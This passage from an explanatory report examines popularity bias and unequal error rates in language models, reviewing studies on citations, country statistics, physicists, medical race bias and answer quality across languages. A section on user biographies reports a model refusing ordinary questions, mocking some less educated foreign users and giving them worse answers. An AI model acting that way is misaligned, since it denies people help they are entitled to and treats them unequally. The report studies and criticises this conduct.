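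No model showed a significant bias when the list had equal numbers of men and women. A general preference for men should have appeared there too, so either GPT-4o's preference depends on the make-up of the list or this part of the test couldn't detect such a small effect. The preference for the more common gender resembles the effect of repeated tables in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, since in both cases what was common in the prompt influenced the answer without adding evidence. The test doesn't measure whether a famous author's name would have a larger effect, because it included no famous authors.

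### How post-training can favour the familiar

Post-training may lead a model to favour familiar answers, even if it could produce a wide range of answers after pretraining. In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. People may prefer an answer partly because it reads like text they have seen before, which researchers call typicality bias.

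This preference can narrow a model's answers even when the options are equally good. Suppose a pretrained model gives three equally good hotels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Post-training typically maximizes a reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. If raters' taste for the familiar adds α times the logarithm of an answer's pretrained probability p to the reward, and the penalty has weight β, the best new probability is proportional to

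p^(1 + α/β).

When α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the three hotels get 78%, 20% and 2%. The best-known hotel gains although nobody rated it higher for quality.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence of this preference from Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that among equally correct answers, raters tended to favour those to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability. This supports the first step of the explanation, but raters may have preferred the likelier answers because they were clearer or more useful.

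*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides separate evidence that post-trained models can have very narrow outputs. In one test, models should have chosen evenly among several options but gave the same option more than 94% of the time. The paper attributes this to post-training.

Besides raters' taste, repetition in the training data can make a model favor the same choices. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The same paper cites research in which training on example answers preserved variety but training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA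 questions. Agreement is desirable when a question has one correct answer, though, so that figure is weak evidence about recommendations. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* notes that variety can be lost at different stages in different models, and that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match.

Verbalized Sampling can recover some of the variety without further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one according to those probabilities. Someone looking for a hotel could do the same and see options that a single answer would leave out. This would not correct popularity bias from pretraining, because the probabilities could still favour the best-known hotel.

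Models can also give similar answers without choosing the best-known one. In *The One-Word Census*, they converged on carrot, although potato is the more common word. To test whether post-training causes popularity bias, researchers could run Jinadu and colleagues' experiment on an open model before and after post-training. If the swap changed more recommendations after post-training than before, and random variation didn't explain the difference, post-training would be the likely cause.

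### People, search engines and amplification

People and older software also favour the famous. Jinadu and colleagues cite an experiment by Tomkins and co-authors (2017) as evidence that prestige influences human peer reviewers. Barolo and colleagues note that services such as Google Scholar rely mainly on citation counts and similar measures, which favour established researchers. A model that favours famous scholars might therefore be no worse than the alternatives.

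The citation studies provide the best evidence that models favour well-known work more than people do, because they compare both on the same task. But people don't choose citations on merit alone. In Liu and colleagues' data, people cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases where the researchers could trace the connection, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% for the models. Some of the less cited works in human reference lists may be there because the authors knew each other, and a model that left them out would look more biased towards fame even if it hadn't overlooked better work.

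The studies of scholars and celebrated figures don't establish that models amplify the preference for well-known people, because Barolo and colleagues compared the models' choices with all authors in a database rather than with search engine results, and Goethals and Rhue had no human answers for comparison. Web search doesn't necessarily broaden a model's recommendations. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in a follow-up also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 22 models and found that web search made Gemini models' lists of physicists more accurate but less diverse.

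In a counterexample involving films, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2024) found less popularity bias in recommendations from language models than in those from traditional recommendation software, according to Jinadu and colleagues. The result may not carry over to hotels or other products, but it shows that findings about popularity bias can depend on both the subject and the system used for comparison.

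Researchers could measure amplification without using citations as the standard by giving human experts the same ten papers that Jinadu and colleagues gave the models. One group would see the real details and another would see the swapped details. If the swap shifted the experts' choices as much as it shifted GPT-5.4's, the model would be reproducing a human habit rather than amplifying it.

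## Testing whether errors fall more heavily on under-represented groups

If language models learn most about the people and places that appear often in their training text, they should make more errors about groups that people have written less about. Claim (d), that errors fall more heavily on under-represented groups, covers three questions. A model may be wrong more often when it is asked about a group, by members of the group, or in the group's language. A Kenyan student who asks in Swahili about a Kenyan politician could run into all three problems at once, so a test needs to change the subject, the user, or the language while keeping the other two fixed.

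Two groups can also have equal error rates when the errors in only one of them are biased in one direction. Suppose a model misjudges how ill people are in 20% of cases in each of two groups of patients. In one group it overestimates as often as it underestimates, but in the other every error is an underestimate. Only in the second group would the errors consistently lead to too little treatment. Testers have to record the direction of each error to notice this.

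### How exposure alone can produce a gap

Some invented figures show how this could happen. A model gets 10% of questions wrong about well-documented people and 50% wrong about everyone else, whatever group they belong to. In group A, 80% of people are well documented, compared with 30% in group B. The overall error rates are

A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

B: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%.

Among people with equal exposure, the gap vanishes. Yet the model still makes about twice as many errors about members of group B.

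Now suppose the model is wrong about poorly documented members of group B 60% of the time instead of 50%. Group B's error rate rises to 45%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 27. The gap that remains after adjusting for exposure depends on which group's mix of well and poorly documented people the tester uses. If both groups had A's mix, their error rates would be 18% and 20%, a gap of 2 points. With B's mix, they would be 38% and 45%, a gap of 7. Reporting the error rate at each level of exposure avoids this choice and shows that the extra errors all concern poorly documented people.

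Adjusting for exposure makes sense for testing whether a lack of text explains the gap, since the remedy might then be more text or a web search. It is much less suitable for measuring who bears the errors, because an error about a member of group B is no less harmful if the model would be equally wrong about an obscure member of group A.

Adjusting for exposure can also hide discrimination that reduced the exposure. *Female scholars need to achieve more for equal public recognition* (Schellekens, Holstege and Yasseri, 2019) found that women scholars were less likely to have a Wikipedia article than men with similar achievements. A test that compares only women and men who have articles leaves out this disadvantage. Women with articles may also be more accomplished than men with articles, which could make a model look fairer than it is.

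### Statistics about 200 countries

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, tested whether models recall the same kinds of facts equally well for different countries. They put 2,225 questions to each of 20 models from 2023, using 11 World Bank statistics such as population, unemployment and access to electricity. They measured the error as

|a − b| / max(a, b),

where a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. Zero means a perfect answer, and values near 1 mean that one number is many times the other.

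The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, and 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. Even random groups of countries would show some gap between the best and worst groups, so the researchers measured that gap too. For almost every model, the gaps by region and income were much larger than the gaps between random groups.

It is less clear that a lack of text causes these errors. The researchers suspect it does, but they didn't count how often each country or statistic appears in training data. Errors correlated only weakly with population (−0.14) and total economic output (−0.19). But neither measures exposure well, and a few very large countries can dominate a correlation based on raw totals. The World Bank publishes these statistics for nearly every country, so the models may well have trained on most of them at least once, but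 other writers probably repeat Germany's figures more often than Malawi's.

The choice of measure may also create some of the gap. Carbon dioxide emissions per person were among the statistics that contributed most to it. A guess that is 0.2 tonnes too high gives an error of 0.67 for a country that emits 0.1 tonnes per person, but about 0.01 for one that emits 15. Access to electricity is also easier to guess for rich countries, because it is close to 100% in nearly all of them. Comparing each model with a simple rule, such as always giving the average for the country's income group, would help separate knowledge of a country from a lucky guess.

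WorldBench can't show whether models make poor countries look poorer than they are, because it doesn't measure the direction of errors. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the model's answer and the true value would show this.

Web search nearly removed the income gap in Cohere's Command, the one model tested with and without it. The model's average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This suggests that missing knowledge caused much of the gap. However, these statistics are easy to find online for every country, so search may help less with facts that few websites mention.

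### Physicists with similar careers

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of gender and prominence. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe 100,000 physicists or reply "Not recognized". A model counted as recognizing a physicist if its description passed a check of details such as affiliations and collaborators, so failures include abstentions and false descriptions.

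The table shows the estimated chance of recognition, with the chance of having a Wikipedia page for comparison. The adjusted figures account for citations, number of publications and career stage.

| | Women | Men | Women, adjusted | Men, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80% | 2.79% | 1.52% | 2.34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45% | 1.27% | 0.59% | 1.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.24% | 0.83% | 0.45% | 0.69% |
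| Wikipedia | 0.64% | 1.26% | 1.12% | 1.07% |

Claude was 3.5 times as likely to recognize a man as it was to recognize a woman. Adjusting for differences in their careers reduced this to 1.5 times, so those differences explain much of the gap but not all. The same adjustment eliminated Wikipedia's gap, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that models amplify gender disparities.

This suggests a bias that scarcity of text doesn't explain, but it doesn't establish one, because the researchers adjusted for people's careers and not for how much had been written about them. Two physicists with the same number of citations may differ greatly in how often journalists, universities and conference organizers write about them. Whether someone has a Wikipedia page is also a weak indicator of how much else has been written about them. On the other hand, if discrimination has lowered women's citation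 counts, adjusting for citations hides part of the disadvantage.

Among physicists with more than 10,000 citations, Claude recognized 71% of men and 57% of women. Liu and colleagues describe the gap as smaller in this group. The ratio of men's to women's recognition rates does fall, to about 1.2, but the difference between the rates grows from less than 1 percentage point to 14. Reporting only one of these measures could make the same results look either reassuring or alarming.

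Smaller samples gave less certain results. In health sciences, GPT-4o recognized an estimated 43.0% of highly cited women and 45.9% of highly cited men, with overlapping margins of error. The gap may also depend on the direction of the question. When the researchers supplied a physicist's field and affiliations and asked for the name, the estimated success rates were 26% for women and 27% for men. The margin of error for women was 11 points, so a moderate gap could exist.

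Fifty-three physicists gained a Wikipedia page between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Compared with similar physicists, they were an estimated 27 percentage points more likely to be familiar to Claude, which is evidence that exposure matters. But people often get a page after winning a prize or appearing in the news, so other new text about them may explain part of the increase.

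The regional gaps are harder to attribute to the models. After adjustment, Claude was 4.2 times as likely to recognize a physicist in North America as one in Asia. The ratio was 2.7 for Wikipedia and 2.5 for Gemini, so Gemini did not widen Wikipedia's gap between these regions. The fact-check also required names to match closely, which could count against people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

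### When the reference data is incomplete

*Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 researchers, grouped by field, region and citation count. All three models recalled more coauthors of highly cited researchers, as the long-tail effect predicts. For researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa, one model showed no significant difference between the highly cited and the less cited, which the paper describes as more balanced.

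That conclusion is too favorable. Each citation group for the region had only about 100 researchers, so the test could have missed a real difference. Equal recall could also mean that the model knew little about either group.

The study used two databases to check the answers. Google Scholar listed about 15 coauthors per researcher and OpenAlex about 172. Most of the coauthors on Google Scholar were probably in OpenAlex too. The average overlap between the lists was only 0.08, where 1 would mean identical lists, but the highest possible overlap for lists of 15 and 172 names is about 0.09 on this measure.

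A bigger problem is that the researchers removed refusals, as well as any lists of coauthors that the databases didn't support. If a database has a poor record of someone's work, a correct list may look invented. Removing lists that were in fact invented discards a model's worst failures. If these failures were more common for one region, the remaining answers would understate the gap between regions.

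### Refusals and invented names

How testers treat refusals can change which group appears to fare worse. For example, a model might answer 40 of 100 questions about one group correctly and 10 wrongly, and decline the other 50. For another group, it might answer 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. If testers exclude refusals, accuracy is 80% for the first group and 70% for the second, even though the model gave far fewer correct answers about the first. Counting every refusal as an error can also mislead, as the comparison of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA showed. WorldBench excluded about 11% of answers, including some refusals, because its software could not extract a number from them.

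Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, separated the two kinds of failure. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name company founders, Oscar-winning actors and Nobel laureates. The table shows the miss rate (the share of attempts that failed to produce the right name) with the models' randomness set to its minimum.

| | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
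|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Actors | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on women than on men among Oscar-winning actors, but better among laureates. Exposure may explain the difference. Women laureates had 260% more Google results than the men on average, while women who had won Oscars had 17% fewer. This pattern fits exposure better than a general tendency to do worse on women, although a few very famous women could account for much of the laureates' average. GPT-4's 2.0% rate is also uncertain because only about 5% of laureates are women, so it corresponds to roughly one person.

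GPT-4 missed male founders more often than female founders, but which group it did worse on depends on whether the measure is missing answers or false ones. It was more likely to decline to answer when the founder was a man and to invent a name when the founder was a woman.

### Errors that lean one way

For companies founded by women, 33% of the names in GPT-4's answers were men's. For companies founded by men, only 5% were women's. Some of the men may have been real co-founders, since the models often gave several names. Even so, women founded more than half of the law and policy companies on the list but made up only about 20% of the names the models gave for that industry. A lack of text can explain why a model fails to name a founder, but not why its wrong answers are mostly men. This pattern suggests that the model relied on an association between founders and men.

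By contrast, about 15% of the wrong names GPT-4 gave for Nobel laureates were women's, three times the share of women among real winners. In physics, the only woman it wrongly named was Marie Curie. Like the opinions that Llama 2 credited to Justice Story, these errors suggest overuse of a familiar name.

Models can also make medical errors about race even when there is plenty of text on the subject, because some of that text is wrong or out of date. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four commercial models on beliefs about race that medical research has discredited. According to the summary in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, models including GPT-4 and Claude gave race-based answers about lung capacity, skin thickness and kidney function.

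The kidney example shows why the direction of an error matters. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a widely used 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A model that still applies this adjustment makes a Black patient's kidneys look about 16% healthier than a white patient's with the same test result, which could delay treatment. The formula was standard for years before doctors abandoned the adjustment, so this may be a case of claim (b), in which a model repeats a common falsehood instead of a rarer truth. But how often each version appears in the training data is unknown.

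A model can also apply the adjustment without mentioning race. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes a way to check for this, using 20,000 simulated patients who differ in age, sex, race and blood-test result. Researchers ask the model to estimate each patient's kidney function, then look for differences by race that the other details don't explain.

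*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* tested GPT-3.5 on medical reports for 200 patients. It found biased changes to patient information in 16 reports and significant racial differences in diagnosis in 21. In one example, the model invented a safari trip to South Africa for Black men. The diagnoses differed even when everything except race was the same, so a shortage of text about the illness can't explain them. This is stronger evidence of bias than a comparison between different patients.

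Language models exaggerate some links between race and disease but not others. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* cites research in which GPT-4 overestimated how common prostate cancer is among Black people but was close to the true figure for colon cancer. The paper's own test of three chatbots found no general tendency to overestimate how common cancer is among Black and Hispanic people.

In a University College Dublin study, participants in Ireland and India looked for LGBTQIA+ elected representatives, some using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and others using Google. According to UCD's *ChatGPT’s LGBTQIA+-related answers up to 84% less accurate than Google searches* (2025), ChatGPT invented politicians and wrongly described some real ones as gay. Some participants believed these descriptions, and participants were more likely to trust ChatGPT's answers than Google's results.

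The study doesn't show that ChatGPT made more errors about LGBTQIA+ politicians than about others, because UCD reports no comparison with other politicians. Google could also retrieve current pages, which GPT-3.5 could not. UCD's headline figure, that Google produced 84% more correct answers on two questions, is also ambiguous. If that is a relative increase, ChatGPT's accuracy on those questions was about 46% lower than Google's, not 84%.

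### True statistics applied to individuals

A model can get the facts about a group right and still treat its members unfairly. In *Fact-or-Fair*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy and fairness separately, using 19 US statistics such as rates of employment, crime and disease. They first asked models which group had the highest or lowest figure. GPT-4o was right 95.6% of the time when choosing between men and women, but only 54.6% of the time when choosing among four racial groups. Guessing would be right 50% and 25% of the time, respectively.

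The researchers then asked six models to choose among people in everyday situations, such as which of four people was least likely to have shoplifted. The models were told only each person's name, age, gender and race. When the prompt also stated which racial group had the highest national rate, GPT-4o chose someone from that group for the corresponding question 49.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. The prompt supplied the statistic, so a lack of training text can't explain this result.

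Whether an answer is an error depends on how someone uses it. Suppose 2% of one group and 1% of another have committed some offence. A person picked at random from the first group is twice as likely to have done so, but there is still a 98% chance that they haven't. A model may give both percentages accurately and still be wrong to accuse someone because of them. Huang and colleagues scored models as fairer when they spread their choices across groups. A security guard would usually find it more useful to be told that the descriptions provide no good basis for a choice.

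Models can also misstate what members of a group believe. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested eleven models that simulated survey respondents from details such as ethnic origin, age and education. The models often erased or reversed real differences in attitudes, with the largest errors for religion and ethnic origin. For example, real respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six of the models reversed this difference.

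*Belief-Sim* (2026) had models predict how susceptible people are to misinformation. In one test, demographic details were designed to carry no useful information, but changing someone's education or the area where they lived still altered some predictions, more so in Llama and DeepSeek models than in Mistral's. This suggests that the models relied on stereotypes instead of relevant information.

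### The same question from different people

Testing whether models give worse answers to particular users is simpler in one respect, because the questions and correct answers can stay the same for every user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of a user before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The models they tested date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

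The table gives accuracy on 1,000 science questions for one set of biographies. The two biographies for each country were nearly identical apart from education.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
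| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian user, although it answered most of the questions correctly for other users. How often the facts appeared in its training text can't explain this drop, because the facts were the same for every user. The result is some of the clearest evidence in this area of a bias that isn't caused by scarcity of text.

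Llama's results are harder to interpret. It did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the biography itself may have lowered its score. With other biographies of educated Americans, it scored 89% to 90%. Claude's score for less educated Iranians also rose to about 80% with different biographies. Even with thousands of answers, one or two biographies per group are too few, because some other detail in the text may cause the difference. Testing dozens of biographies for each group would give a better estimate.

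Refusals account for part of Claude's drop. Averaged over both question sets, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. It refused to answer questions about subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and drugs for some of these users, but answered the same questions for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of the refusals they examined for less educated users.

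In some of these responses, Claude may have been playing the person in the biography, which was written in the first person, instead of answering that person. In one, it announced that it was speaking broken English and then wrote in an exaggerated accent. Imitating the user would still be a serious failure in an assistant, but it differs from deliberately giving someone worse information. Labelling the biography as a description of the user would help to distinguish the two.

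The second question set was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Claude's accuracy on it fell from 78.2% without a biography to 66.2% with the less educated Iranian's biography. The paper suggests that post-training may contribute, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their beliefs, but the experiment didn't test this. The size of the problem and the users it affects depend on the model. GPT-4 showed no significant difference with these biographies, but with another set of biographies its science accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users.

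### Errors in different languages

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no significant correlation between hallucination rates in a language and that language's share of a large web collection or the size of its Wikipedia. The study tested 11 small open models in 30 languages, using 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles. Sindhi had the lowest average rate, at 5.8% of tokens, even though its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%.

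People couldn't check every answer, so the researchers trained another model to detect false passages and corrected for its mistakes. Their estimate was

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens).

Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens. With a precision of 0.8, about 800 of the flagged tokens are false. With a recall of 0.5, those 800 are half of all the false tokens, so the estimated total is 1,600, or 16% of all tokens.

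The correction depends on accurate estimates of the detector's precision and recall. The researchers had human labels for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, all languages with a lot of text. For the other 25, they relied on errors that GPT-4 had deliberately inserted into answers. In the five languages with both kinds of label, the hallucination rates estimated from each kind had a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't show that the method works equally well in Sindhi. If the detector misses a larger share of natural errors in Sindhi than of the errors GPT-4 inserted, the true rate there is higher than 5.8%.

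A low rate per token also doesn't mean users get equally useful answers. The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and the study didn't measure how many of the relevant facts the answers included, so a short, vague answer could score well. With 30 languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship with the amount of text.

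*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) did find a difference. It checked biographies that models wrote in 19 languages against Wikipedia pages, and found that hallucination rates varied, especially between languages with a lot of text and those with little. Biographies depend heavily on names and dates, which may make gaps in knowledge easier to detect. But this kind of test may count a true statement as unsupported if the Wikipedia page is too short to include it.

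The Sindhi and Hebrew questions also covered different subjects, because ul Islam and colleagues took articles at random from each language's own Wikipedia. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses a common dataset to compare models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. To isolate the effect of language, testers would also need to translate the same questions into every language and check all the answers against the same facts. If a model can name an Icelandic novelist's first book when asked in English but not in Icelandic, it has learned the fact but can't reliably use it in both languages.
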